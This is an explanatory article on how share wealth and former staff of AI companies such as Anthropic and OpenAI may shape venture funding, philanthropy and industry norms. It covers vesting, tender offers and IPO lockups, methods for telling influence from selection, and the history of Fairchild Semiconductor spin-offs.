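# How AI company wealth and former staff affect venture funding, philanthropy and industry norms

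## How money and people leave an AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. These companies pay their staff partly in shares, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares have risen so fast in the past few years that thousands of researchers, engineers and office staff have become rich. When Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion worth, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is about $44 million per employee, but the average is misleading because people who joined early got their shares at a small fraction of today's price.

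Some of these people stay at the company. Others start companies or join a rival or nonprofit. Both groups invest and give money away. Their choices can change which start-ups get venture funding, which causes philanthropists fund, and how AI firms expect one another to behave. It is hard to tell whether the company caused such a change or hired people who would have done the same anyway.

### Pay in shares

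Young technology companies pay employees in shares because they are short of cash and because employees who own part of the firm gain when it grows. Many grant stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Others promise to give employees free shares at a later date.

In both cases the employee earns the shares by staying, a process called vesting. A common schedule runs for four years, and anyone who leaves within the first year gets nothing. People who leave later keep the shares that have vested and lose the rest, so a rising share price can keep someone in a job they would otherwise quit.

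Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, joins an AI company while it is small. The company grants her options on 40,000 shares at $1 each, and 10,000 of them vest each year. She buys each batch as it vests. By her third anniversary, outside investors are paying $50 a share, so her 30,000 shares are worth $1.5 million on paper. She cannot easily sell them, because the company is private, its shares have no open market, and she needs its permission to sell. If she resigns now, she also gives up the option to buy the last 10,000 shares, worth $500,000, for $10,000.

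### Turning shares into cash

Ruth needs a liquidity event, an occasion when holders can turn shares into cash. For staff of private AI companies, this has usually been a tender offer, in which the company organises a sale at a fixed price and employees choose how much to sell, up to a limit. Fortune (2025) described such sales as a way for start-ups to keep talented people without listing or finding a buyer for the whole firm. In the OpenAI sale that Fortune covered, current and former employees could take part if they had spent at least two years at the company. They sold roughly $6.6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

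In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff itself, without outside buyers, at a valuation of $852 billion, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Employees do not always want to sell. Earlier in 2026, investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic shares from staff, but the staff sold less than that. 金融界 relayed one possible reason, that some of them expected to do better by waiting for the stock-market listing. Ruth, who is more cautious, sells 10,000 shares in her company's tender offer and receives $500,000 before tax.

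In a takeover, the buyer pays for vested shares in cash or its own stock. It usually replaces unvested shares with its own shares that continue to vest, which gives employees a reason to stay. Google bought DeepMind this way in 2014.

The largest sums come with an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. Very little of the money raised on the day goes to staff. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of its offering at about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company received $91.6 billion of that, and existing holders who sold in the offering received the remaining $2 billion or so. The other holders gained a market in which they could sell later.

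A lockup bars insiders from selling most of their shares for a period after the listing. It is a contractual restriction that the banks running the offering ask for so that a rush of insider selling does not sink the price. The customary length is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's lockup ends in stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts this first release at up to 315 million shares, including those of former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders. They were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares, some of them belonging to outside investors, are released on 15 December,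 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow soon after the company publishes its results for 2026.

The last restrictions can run to 180 days for most holders and 365 for the seven co-founders, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the share price can change while they wait. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 four days later. In early December 2026 most of the staff's fortune was still on paper, and the cash they had invested or given away must have come largely from salaries, earlier tender offers and that first tenth.

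Ruth's company goes public in her fifth year, at $100 a share. She now owns 30,000 shares. She sells 3,000 on the first day for $300,000 and has to wait six months before she can sell the other 27,000. By then the price is $80, so those shares are worth $540,000 less than on the first day.

### Who owns the main companies

How soon an employee can sell shares depends on who owns the employer. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Amazon owns nearly 15% of it and Google about 14%, according to figures cited by Dina. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes a special share that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect the majority of the board. A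 buyer would have little hope of taking over Anthropic against the founders' wishes, so employees can largely rule out a hostile takeover as a way to get paid for their shares.

OpenAI is not publicly traded. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that corporation and owns a large part of it. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026) but has since delayed it to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In the meantime it sells shares privately, and it reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T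 valuation*, 2026). Until the IPO, staff depend mainly on tender offers to sell their shares.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades. Meta, which also trains large models, went public in 2012. Employees of both companies can generally sell their shares soon after they vest. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

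Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company answer to the shareholders' interests, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the named benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. This duty is looser than it sounds, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Unlike a charity, a public benefit corporation pays tax and may pay dividends, and people who give it money get no tax deduction.

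### Giving and investing

Ruth wants to give some of her money away but has no time to choose charities. She transfers 5,000 shares, worth $400,000, to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity Charitable. The sponsor becomes the legal owner of the shares, sells them and invests the proceeds. Ruth can immediately claim a tax deduction for the full $400,000, within a yearly limit tied to her income, and she never pays tax on the shares' gain in value. She can recommend grants at any time, and the sponsor nearly always follows her advice. In the first year she recommends $20,000 for a food bank, a payout rate of 5%. She could have recommended nothing, because donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes points out. Some employers add to gifts like hers, and Anthropic does so with its own shares.

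Someone much richer than Ruth might set up a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The donor picks the board and can hire staff to find and judge projects. In return, US tax law requires the foundation to spend roughly 5% of its assets each year and publish a list of its grants. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund also publishes its grants, but it doesn't have to reveal which donor recommended each one. People trying to follow AI money into philanthropy therefore lose sight of much of it when it enters such a fund, and may see it again years later under the sponsor's name.

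Ruth also sells 10,000 shares for $800,000. A friend from work has just resigned to start a software company and asks her to invest. She puts in $100,000 at a valuation of $5 million and gets 2% of the business. This makes her an angel investor, someone who puts their own money into a very young company. She will probably lose the whole $100,000, but if the start-up succeeds, her stake could be worth more than everything she earned as an engineer, even after later investors dilute it. Her friend also benefits because Ruth knows the technology, can recommend people to hire, and gives the company some credibility with larger investors.

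Those larger investors are mostly venture capital funds. A small firm of managers raises money for a fund from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy people, and invests it in private start-ups. A fund typically lasts about ten years, and the managers commonly take about 2% of it a year in fees and a fifth of the profits. Most of a fund's investments return little, so it depends on a few very large successes, and managers compete hard to find promising founders early. Experience at a well-known AI company is one of the signs they look for. Ruth could invest in such a fund or try to raise one herself.

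| What happens to Ruth's 40,000 shares | Shares | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offer, year 3 | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 in cash |
| First day of trading, year 5 | 3,000 | $100 | $300,000 in cash |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund, after the lockup | 5,000 | $80 | $400,000 for charity |
| Sale after the lockup | 10,000 | $80 | $800,000 in cash, $100,000 of it for the start-up |
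| Shares she keeps | 12,000 | $80 | $960,000 on paper |

### What people take with them

A researcher can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on the Monday because California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. The researcher must leave the old employer's trade secrets behind, but brings along working habits, friendships and opinions about how to build AI safely. If enough people across different firms share an opinion, it may become a norm.

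A norm is a practice that firms expect of one another. If one AI company decides to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to publish the results, that is the company's own policy, which it can drop at any time without explanation. The practice becomes a norm when most of its competitors do the same, and their staff, customers and rivals complain if a company releases a model without such tests. No court will punish a firm for breaking the norm unless a legislature makes the tests compulsory, which turns the norm into a law. These categories overlap in practice, since companies sometimes adopt a policy because they expect a law, and legislators often copy what the better firms already do.

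Some opinions common at AI companies are older than the companies. Effective altruism is a movement that took shape in Oxford around 2010 and urges people to give and work where evidence and reasoning suggest they do the most good. Its early members cared mostly about global poverty. Many later came to think that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and that AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, was among the best uses of a career or a donation. Several of Anthropic's early employees and backers had ties to the movement, though many people who work on AI safety have none. An Anthropic engineer who gives a million dollars to a safety charity in 2027 may have planned to give a smaller amount, from a smaller salary, before the company existed.

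## How to tell influence from the selection of like-minded people

Influence is a change in what people or organisations do that would not have happened without the company, its money or its former staff. Selection is the gathering of people who already shared certain views or abilities. An Anthropic engineer who gives $1 million to a safety charity in 2027 might have given $20,000 that year if she had gone to work at a bank. In that case, the company's influence on her gift is the $980,000 difference, even if nobody changed her mind. The remaining $20,000 reflects selection, because Anthropic hired someone who already cared about AI safety.

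Nobody can observe what she would have given as a banker. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares researchers with this problem to teenagers deciding whether to stay at school. The teenagers can see how older friends have fared, but not how those friends would have fared if they had chosen differently. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other people, and the estimate depends heavily on which people they pick.

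### What staff did before they joined

The simplest choice is a comparison group of people who resemble the staff in age, training and occupation but never worked at the company. The gap between the two groups then has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the company + prior difference

To be exact, let Y₁ be what a person does after joining the company, and Y₀ what the same person would have done otherwise. Then:

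average Y₁ of staff − average Y₀ of others = (average Y₁ of staff − average Y₀ of staff) + (average Y₀ of staff − average Y₀ of others)

The first bracket is influence and the second is selection. Both contain the average Y₀ of staff, which is the quantity nobody can observe.

In an invented example, 40 of a company's 100 staff give to a certain cause, compared with 5 of 100 similar engineers elsewhere. The gap is 35 percentage points, but 30 of those 40 staff gave to the cause before they joined. If 5 of the other engineers were also giving at that time, the gap was already 30 − 5 = 25 points. That leaves 10 points to explain, rather than the full 35 that a journalist might credit to the company's culture.

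Those 10 points count as influence only if the new givers would not have started anyway. The other engineers' rate stayed at 5, so giving probably did not rise among engineers in general. But engineers with no interest in the cause are a poor comparison for people who cared enough to join a company associated with it. Engineers who turned down an offer from the company, perhaps because a spouse could not move, would be a better comparison. If 30 in 100 of them gave at the outset and 38 give now, their rate rose 8 points without their working there, so the company would account for only 2 of the 10 points.

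Comparing employees' giving before and after they were hired also requires that nobody took the job in order to give. Some effective altruists take well-paid jobs to donate much of their salary. They make their first large gift after they are hired, even though they had planned to give before they joined.

The 10 points may also understate the company's influence. If 6 of the 30 earlier givers would have lost interest without generous colleagues, the company kept them giving, but a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show it. Counting givers also ignores the size of their gifts. If the earlier givers went from $2,000 a year each to $200,000, the charity's income would increase greatly while the share of staff who give stayed the same.

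Manski recommends starting with what the data alone show, then adding assumptions one at a time. In the invented company, anywhere from 0 to 100% of staff might have given without the company, so the data alone put the effect between −60 and 40 percentage points. Each added assumption narrows that range, but critics can dispute it.

| Assumptions about the 100 staff | Points due to the company |
|---|---|
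| None | −60 to 40 |
| The 30 earlier givers would have carried on | −60 to 10 |
| As above, and the company put nobody off giving | 0 to 10 |
| Without the company, staff would have behaved like the engineers who declined an offer | 2 |

### Four ways a company can change what people do

Wealth lets people act on views they already held. The engineer who gave $1 million, for example, chose the charity because of her convictions, and the value of her shares determined how much she gave. If wealth is having this effect, a person's gifts should rise with the value of her shares and jump when she is able to sell them, but they should go to much the same causes she favoured before.

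Colleagues can change a person's views. Someone who arrives indifferent to AI risk may start to worry about it after working for three years with people who do. If colleagues have this effect, staff opinions should shift after the hiring date, even among those who own few shares.

Contacts help people find funding and work. A former employee may know a future co-founder, a charity director or a partner at a venture capital firm. If contacts matter, people who overlapped at the company should fund and hire each other more often than people who worked there in different years.

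The employer's name works as a signal to investors. An investor who cannot judge a young founder's research may treat a past job at OpenAI as proof that someone competent has already vetted it. The signal can be valuable even if the founder learned nothing there, as long as OpenAI hires able people. The company would then have influenced who gets funding without making anyone a better founder. Once the company becomes famous, its name should also help people who left before then.

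One transaction can involve more than one of these effects. Ruth's investment in her friend's start-up depended on both her share wealth and a contact from work. Finding that former staff invest in each other a great deal does not by itself explain why they do.

### Why similar colleagues prove little

If most people at an AI company support the same charities, they may have influenced one another, or they may have been like-minded before they joined. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) examines whether a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or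 something else moves both.

A simplified version of the linear model in Manski (1991), an earlier draft of the same article, shows why. Suppose an employee's yearly gift equals a personal amount *a*, which depends on her own income and convictions, plus a fraction β of the average gift at the company. Averaging over all the staff gives:

average gift = average *a* + β × average gift

and therefore

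average gift = average *a* / (1 − β)

At one company the personal amounts average $1,000 and β is 0.5, so colleagues' influence on one another doubles the average gift to $2,000. At another company β is zero, but the staff are keener to give, and each gives $2,000 without being influenced by colleagues. The two companies' donation records look the same. To tell the companies apart, a researcher would need to learn the staff's personal amounts from another source, because collecting more donation records would not reveal them.

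The researcher also has to know which group influences the people being studied. An engineer might be influenced by her team, the whole company, or friends in effective altruism who work elsewhere. Manski proved that a researcher cannot tell from data on behaviour alone which group influences people, or whether any group does.

People in the same network also experience the same events, which may affect them all. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this *environmental confounding*. For example, when a stock-market listing lets a company's staff all sell shares for the first time in the same month, their gifts will cluster around the same time even if they never discuss charity.

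Shalizi and Thomas (2010) consider a parent's old question in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after Joey, Joey may have inspired him. But they might instead have met at a club for thrill-seekers, or become friends over a love of roller-coasters that came from a reckless temperament nobody recorded. The bridge might also be collapsing. The unrecorded temperament is the most troublesome explanation because Joey's jump is a clue to his own temperament and, since the two are friends, to Ian's. Ian's temperament in turn predicts whether he will jump, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it.

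Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong assumptions, no amount of observation can separate influence between friends from similarity caused by a hidden trait that also drew them together. Accounting for a person's past behaviour does not solve the problem, and neither does checking whether influence seems to run only from the admired person to the admirer. They simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and that one-way pattern still appeared. Measuring the hidden trait would help, or at least measuring the part of it that drives either the friendship or the behaviour. For AI companies, that means finding out what people believed before they applied.

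The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people of two social types made random choices and then copied their neighbours, who were mostly of their own type. After a few hundred steps, one choice had become typical of one type, although type had no direct effect on what people chose. Later in the run, the association reversed. Someone who finds that effective altruists at AI companies favour a certain policy may conclude that their philosophy led them to it, even if they only copied one another.

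### How far simple comparisons overstate influence

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimates how much similarity between friends can be mistaken for influence. It uses data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger during the five months after Yahoo launched a mobile app in July 2007. Two patterns in the data looked like persuasion. The share of adopters was five times as high among the contacts of people who adopted the app as among other people's contacts, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

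For a better comparison, the researchers then matched each user who had an adopting friend with one who had none but was equally likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics that included demographics, location, phone use and reading habits. In the first two-week comparison, people with an adopting friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as users picked at random, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Among people with four or more adopting friends, the random comparison gave an estimate of influence seven times as high as the matched one. Overall, earlier methods overstated influence by 300–700%. Influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions by people who had an adopting friend.

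That figure is an upper limit because matching can account only for traits that were recorded or that correlate with recorded ones. Two friends may both like trying new gadgets, for example, in a way that none of the 46 characteristics captured. Shalizi and Thomas criticised the study on this ground, and Aral and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

Adopting a free phone app is very different from choosing a career or making a million-dollar gift, so the percentages do not carry over to AI companies, but the pattern of errors is more useful. Simple comparisons overstated influence most among the earliest adopters and in clusters where many friends had adopted, because those people were the most alike to begin with. The first hundred employees of an AI company are probably a similar cluster. Separating influence from selection is harder for them in one respect, because many people choose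 an AI company partly for its views, while few choose their friends for their taste in apps.

Researchers now also use matching to study AI staff. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. After firms became sharply more central in this network, they gained value relative to matched firms that had followed a similar path until then. The recruits may have brought valuable knowledge, but engineers may also have recognized which firms were about to do well and moved to them.

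Randomly assigning people to groups would remove the doubt about who chose whom. Aral and colleagues mention research on Dartmouth College roommates that does this, but add that such cases are rare. An AI company could in principle assign new staff to teams at random and later check whether those placed with keen donors gave more. This would only compare the effects of different colleagues, not measure the effect of joining the company, because everyone in the experiment would have chosen to work there.

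### When the stock market decides who lists

Companies choose when to go public, and they may do so just after a breakthrough or just before growth slows. If staff then leave, the listing may not be the cause. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) addresses this problem with a natural experiment. It compares companies affected by stock market falls, which they could not control, with companies that were not affected.

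After a company files to list, its bankers spend some weeks finding out what investors will pay. If the Nasdaq falls during that time, the company is more likely to withdraw. Companies cannot control the market, so when two similar firms file in the same year, one may list and the other stay private by chance. Bernstein compared firms that filed just before the Nasdaq did well for two months with firms that filed just before it did badly.

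Suppose 1,000 firms file to go public just before the market rises, and 800 of them list. Another 1,000 file just before it falls, and 700 list. Over the next three years, 3% of staff in the first group leave for start-ups, compared with 2.5% in the second. If the market swing affects departures only through listing, the extra 100 listings per thousand firms must account for the whole half-point difference. Listing therefore raises departures by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 percentage points among firms whose decision to list depended on the market. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error in the half-point difference by ten, so the method needs many firms.

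Bernstein studied almost 2,000 technology firms and about 45,000 patents. Going public lowered the quality of a firm's patents by about 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited them. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), put the fall at 50%. In Third Way's *Innovator's Dilemma*, a plain-language account of the research, Bernstein adds that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave. Newly public firms also produced more spin-offs, new companies founded by people who had left. As a check, Bernstein found that two-month market swings outside the period when firms were deciding whether to list had no effect on later innovation, so market swings probably affected innovation only through the decision to list.

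Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same method to all staff instead of just inventors. They linked 3,400 firms that filed to go public between 1992 and 2006 to US Census records. For 2,400 of these firms, they could see where workers went next. Three years after the filing, an average of 2.3% of the original staff had moved to a start-up no more than three years old and were among its five highest earners. Completing the listing raised that share by 5.3 percentage points. The increase came mainly from younger and better-paid staff, and it was larger at high-tech firms. Listings did not make people more likely to leave for established companies. The published version, Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2025), confirms that a successful listing leads more high-wage employees to move to start-ups.

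This is good evidence that a listing can cause people to leave and start or join new companies. Among Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, an increase of 5.3 percentage points would mean about 280 extra people in leading jobs at start-ups within three years. That figure is unreliable for several reasons. The estimate applies to firms that would have listed in a good market and withdrawn in a bad one, and Anthropic, given the size of its offering, may not be one of them. The worker records cover 31 states, but not California. Many Anthropic employees could also sell shares privately before the listing, which was much less common in the 1990s.

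OpenAI put off its listing while Anthropic went ahead, but two companies are too few to repeat the same experiment. Nobody could separate the effect of the listing from the other differences between them.

### Windfalls

A stock market listing makes staff richer, raises the employer's standing and changes what it is like to work there, all at about the same time. In *Going Entrepreneurial?*, Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017) tried to separate these explanations for why staff leave for start-ups. At the roughly 800 high-tech firms they studied, an average of 4.7% of staff left for start-ups within three years. At firms that completed their listing because of a favourable market, they estimated the share at 17.5%.

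The researchers tested for wealth using stock-market gains, because shares that a firm had granted to its staff were probably worth more if its industry's shares had risen over the previous two years. Listings in those industries did lead to more departures for start-ups, but only among men. They tested for the employer's reputation by comparing firms with and without venture capital backing. They expected staff at backed firms to gain less from the listing, because those firms already had a good name, but found no such difference. They tested for a change of culture by looking at firms whose chief executive left within two years of the filing, and again found no difference.

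None of these tests cleanly separates the effect of wealth from other causes. The researchers could not see how many shares each person held. When an industry's shares soar, its start-ups also attract investors, so an employee might leave because money is easy to raise and not because she has become rich. By 2020 Babina and colleagues had moved to a different explanation, that public shareholders press for quick results and leave less room for the experimental work some employees prefer. Bernstein thought the departures of inventors were consistent with both a windfall and a duller workplace. The market-swing method shows that the listing made people leave, but not which of the resulting changes was responsible.

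Selection can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. When Babina and colleagues simply compared completed and withdrawn listings, without using the market swings, they found no link between going public and employees leaving for start-ups. They think this is because better firms are both more likely to complete a listing and better at keeping their people, which offset the effect of going public.

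Comparing lottery winners with other players would isolate the effect of wealth more cleanly. Among people who bought the same number of tickets, chance alone decides who wins, so if winners later give more or found more businesses, the money must be the reason. But winners don't gain new colleagues, contacts or an employer's name, so the comparison can't measure those effects. Lottery players may also have little in common with AI engineers, and someone who has wanted for years to fund safety research will spend a windfall differently from someone who has never heard of it.

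Within an AI company, the date people were hired can affect their wealth almost at random. If the share price doubles between March and September, two engineers hired in those months can gain very different amounts from the same job and the same number of options. A rule with a cut-off date, such as the one in Anthropic's donation match, creates a similar divide. Comparing such employees works best when they were hired within a few weeks of each other, because someone who joined two years earlier, when the company was small and obscure, may well have been more committed to its aims. A researcher would also need the company's own records of shares and gifts, because public data would miss many people who give through donor-advised funds.

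### Non-compete law and where founders came from

State courts differ in whether they enforce non-competes, the contracts that bar departing staff from joining or founding a rival. This gives researchers another way to check whether former staff caused a rise in new companies.

Stuart and Sorenson (2003), in *Liquidity Events and the Geographic Distribution of Entrepreneurial Activity*, used this difference to study American biotechnology. New biotech firms appeared at a faster rate near established ones that had recently gone public, and the effect was weaker in states that enforced non-competes. If listings and new firms had risen together only because investors had become keen on biotech, a law about departing employees should have made little difference, so the weaker effect suggests that former staff were founding the new firms. It does not show whether they left because they had become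 rich, had met investors, or had been encouraged by a neighbour's success. States with strict non-compete laws may also be worse places to start a company for other reasons.

A firm's success, financial distress and research spending can each send staff to start-ups. Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, found that financial distress leads employees to leave and found companies, and that this effect too is weaker where courts enforce non-competes. Babina and Howell, in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, found that when a firm spends more on research and development, more of its employees leave to join the founding teams of start-ups, often in a different industry. These employees may be taking ideas that their employer did not want. An AI company that lists its shares while rapidly increasing its research budget would give its staff at least two reasons to leave.

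OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so differences in non-compete law are of little help in comparing them. But their former staff are probably freer to start rivals than the staff of a similar company in a state that enforces non-competes more strictly.

In *Entrepreneurial Spawning*, Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein (2005) traced the founders of venture-backed start-ups between 1986 and 1999 to the public companies where they had worked before. They considered two explanations for why people leave. One is that young firms teach employees how to build a company and introduce them to investors. The other is that large bureaucratic firms reject good ideas and drive out the employees who propose them. Public companies in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts that had once been venture-backed themselves produced the most founders, and the researchers concluded that learning and contacts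 matter.

This evidence for influence is weaker than it appears. People who hope to found a company have good reason to work first at a young, venture-backed firm in Silicon Valley, so such firms would produce many founders even if they taught them nothing. The same possibility also complicates Steven Klepper's work on the firms that descended from Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. Tracing founders back to their employers shows which companies they came from, but learning what an employer added would require comparing its former staff with people who had the same ambitions and worked elsewhere.

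### Evidence for particular claims

Many questions about AI companies have no natural experiment and involve too few companies for statistical analysis. Besides experiments and records of behaviour, Manski lists people's own explanations of their actions as a kind of evidence. These can be valuable when we know when they were made. A pledge or blog post from before someone applied for a job at an AI company shows what she believed then, and a funding request shows what a founder planned before an investor got in touch. Recollections are less reliable, since a donor may like to think that she was always generous, and an investor may like to think that he recognised a founder's talent without being influenced by the CV.

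| Claim | Evidence it would need | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Share wealth made staff give more | Gifts by people hired a few weeks apart, whose shares differ greatly in value | Earlier recruits cared more about the cause |
| Colleagues changed employees' views | Views on record before hiring and some years later, for staff and for people who declined an offer | The whole field changed its mind over the same years |
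| A listing made staff leave to found companies | Departures from many firms that filed in the same year, some of which withdrew when the market fell | Research spending or a boom in the industry drew people out |
| Contacts from the company led investors to back former staff | More deals between people who overlapped there than between people who worked there at different times | People who overlapped also work in the same specialism |
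| The company's name helped founders raise money | Investors' responses to the same proposal with and without the employer's name | Investors recognise the founder anyway |
| Former staff carried a safety practice to a rival | Internal drafts or dated statements that show who proposed it, and later or no adoption at rivals that hired none of them | A new law, a public incident or pressure from customers |
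| The company's wealth increased total funding for a cause | Funding from all donors before and after, compared with similar causes its staff do not support | Other donors cut back because the new money had arrived |

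## Former staff of Fairchild Semiconductor and PayPal as founders and investors

Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips, and PayPal, an online payments company, are the best-known examples of firms whose former staff founded and funded many other companies. The outcomes of most of those companies are now known, but it is too early to judge most companies founded or funded by former OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

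### The eight who left Shockley

In 1957 eight scientists and engineers working for William Shockley in California, including Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore, Eugene Kleiner and Jean Hoerni, asked his backer, Arnold Beckman, to replace him. Shockley had co-invented the transistor but was a difficult manager. When Beckman did not replace him, the eight looked for other work, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. Arthur Rock, a young New York banker, approached more than 30 companies before Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast maker of aerial cameras, agreed to back the whole group, the Financial Times (2007) recounted.

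Fairchild Camera and Instrument lent Fairchild Semiconductor $1.38 million over 18 months. In return, it controlled the votes through a trust and received an option to buy all the shares for $3 million. The eight founders took 100 shares each, Arthur Rock's bank took 225, and they reserved 300 for future managers, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. With 1,325 shares in total, each founder would receive about $226,000 for his shares if the parent used its option, whatever the firm was worth by then.

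The parent exercised the option in 1959. The Computer History Museum reports that sales were growing fast and exceeded $20 million by 1960. FAB's *Foundations*, an anonymous online history, puts each founder's payment at about $250,000 in stock, which is plausible if the firm had not yet handed out all the reserved shares. The eight now had money of their own but little stake in the firm's further growth.

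Many of them soon left, and so did their colleagues. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, counts 24 chip companies whose main founder came from Fairchild. Signetics started in 1961, Intel in 1968 and AMD in 1969. National Semiconductor is a borderline case because it already existed in Connecticut when it hired Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of manufacturing, to rebuild it in California. By 1980 these four firms had 32% of the American chip market. Fairchild had 7% and had never had more than 13%, so the spin-offs must have done more than take over its customers.

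### What the money did and what the people knew

The 1959 payout to Fairchild Semiconductor's founders was too small to finance a chip industry. When Noyce and Moore founded Intel, they put in about $250,000 each and Rock raised another $2.5 million from other investors, so the founders' own money was about a sixth of the total. Their investment probably helped persuade the others, but Noyce and Moore also had ten years of results, and Rock had known them since 1957.

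Rock arranged Fairchild's funding but never worked there. He learned from the deal that a group of engineers could be worth backing before they had a product. In 1961 he moved from New York to San Francisco and set up Davis & Rock, which the Computer History Museum counts among the earliest important venture firms on the West Coast. He later led the funding of Intel and Apple.

In 1972, two former Fairchild employees started venture firms that are still among the largest. Kleiner founded Kleiner Perkins with Tom Perkins, who came from Hewlett-Packard. Don Valentine, who had sold chips for Fairchild and then for National, founded Sequoia Capital. Both firms invested mainly other people's money. Valentine was not one of the eight and had no founder's share of the payout, so his career is some evidence that industry knowledge mattered more than the windfall. He knew which products customers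 wanted and which engineers could deliver them. Rich investors without that knowledge had found the business hard to judge, as Rock learned from his first 30 or so refusals. Kleiner's wealth may still have mattered, since it let him spend years on an uncertain new business without needing a salary.

### Klepper's inheritance account

Chip making became concentrated in Silicon Valley and car making in Detroit, although neither place had any of its industry's first firms. Klepper argues that this happened because better firms produce more and better spin-offs. Since founders rarely move far, a single excellent firm can fill a region with strong companies within a few decades.

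In his model, a spin-off can be highly competent only if its parent was, and even then it may not be. People who are thinking of leaving go ahead only if they expect to make a profit, which competent founders are more likely to do. Suppose that 80% of competent would-be founders go ahead, compared with 40% of the rest, and that half of those at a good firm are competent. Then the share of would-be founders at the good firm who start a company is:

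0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Ten would-be founders at a good firm start six companies, four of them highly competent, while ten at a weak firm start four companies, none of them highly competent. The good firm's four highly competent spin-offs then produce strong spin-offs of their own.

To test this, Klepper traced all 725 firms that made cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966, including those that soon failed. He also had data on 623 firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987, but he could trace the origins of only some.

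| | Cars in the Detroit area | Chips in Silicon Valley |
|---|---|---|
| First leading firm | Olds Motor Works, 1901 | Fairchild, 1957 |
| Its spin-offs | 7, of which 3 became leading makers | 24, of which 7 reached the top 20 |
| Spin-offs as a share of firms | 48%, against 15% elsewhere | 95%, against 42% elsewhere (larger firms of known origin only) |
| Rate of producing spin-offs, compared with similar firms elsewhere | About 2.8 times as high | About 5.2 times as high, or 2.3 times without Fairchild |
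| Reduction in yearly risk of closing for spin-offs of leading firms | 87% (the nine that started largest) | 84% |

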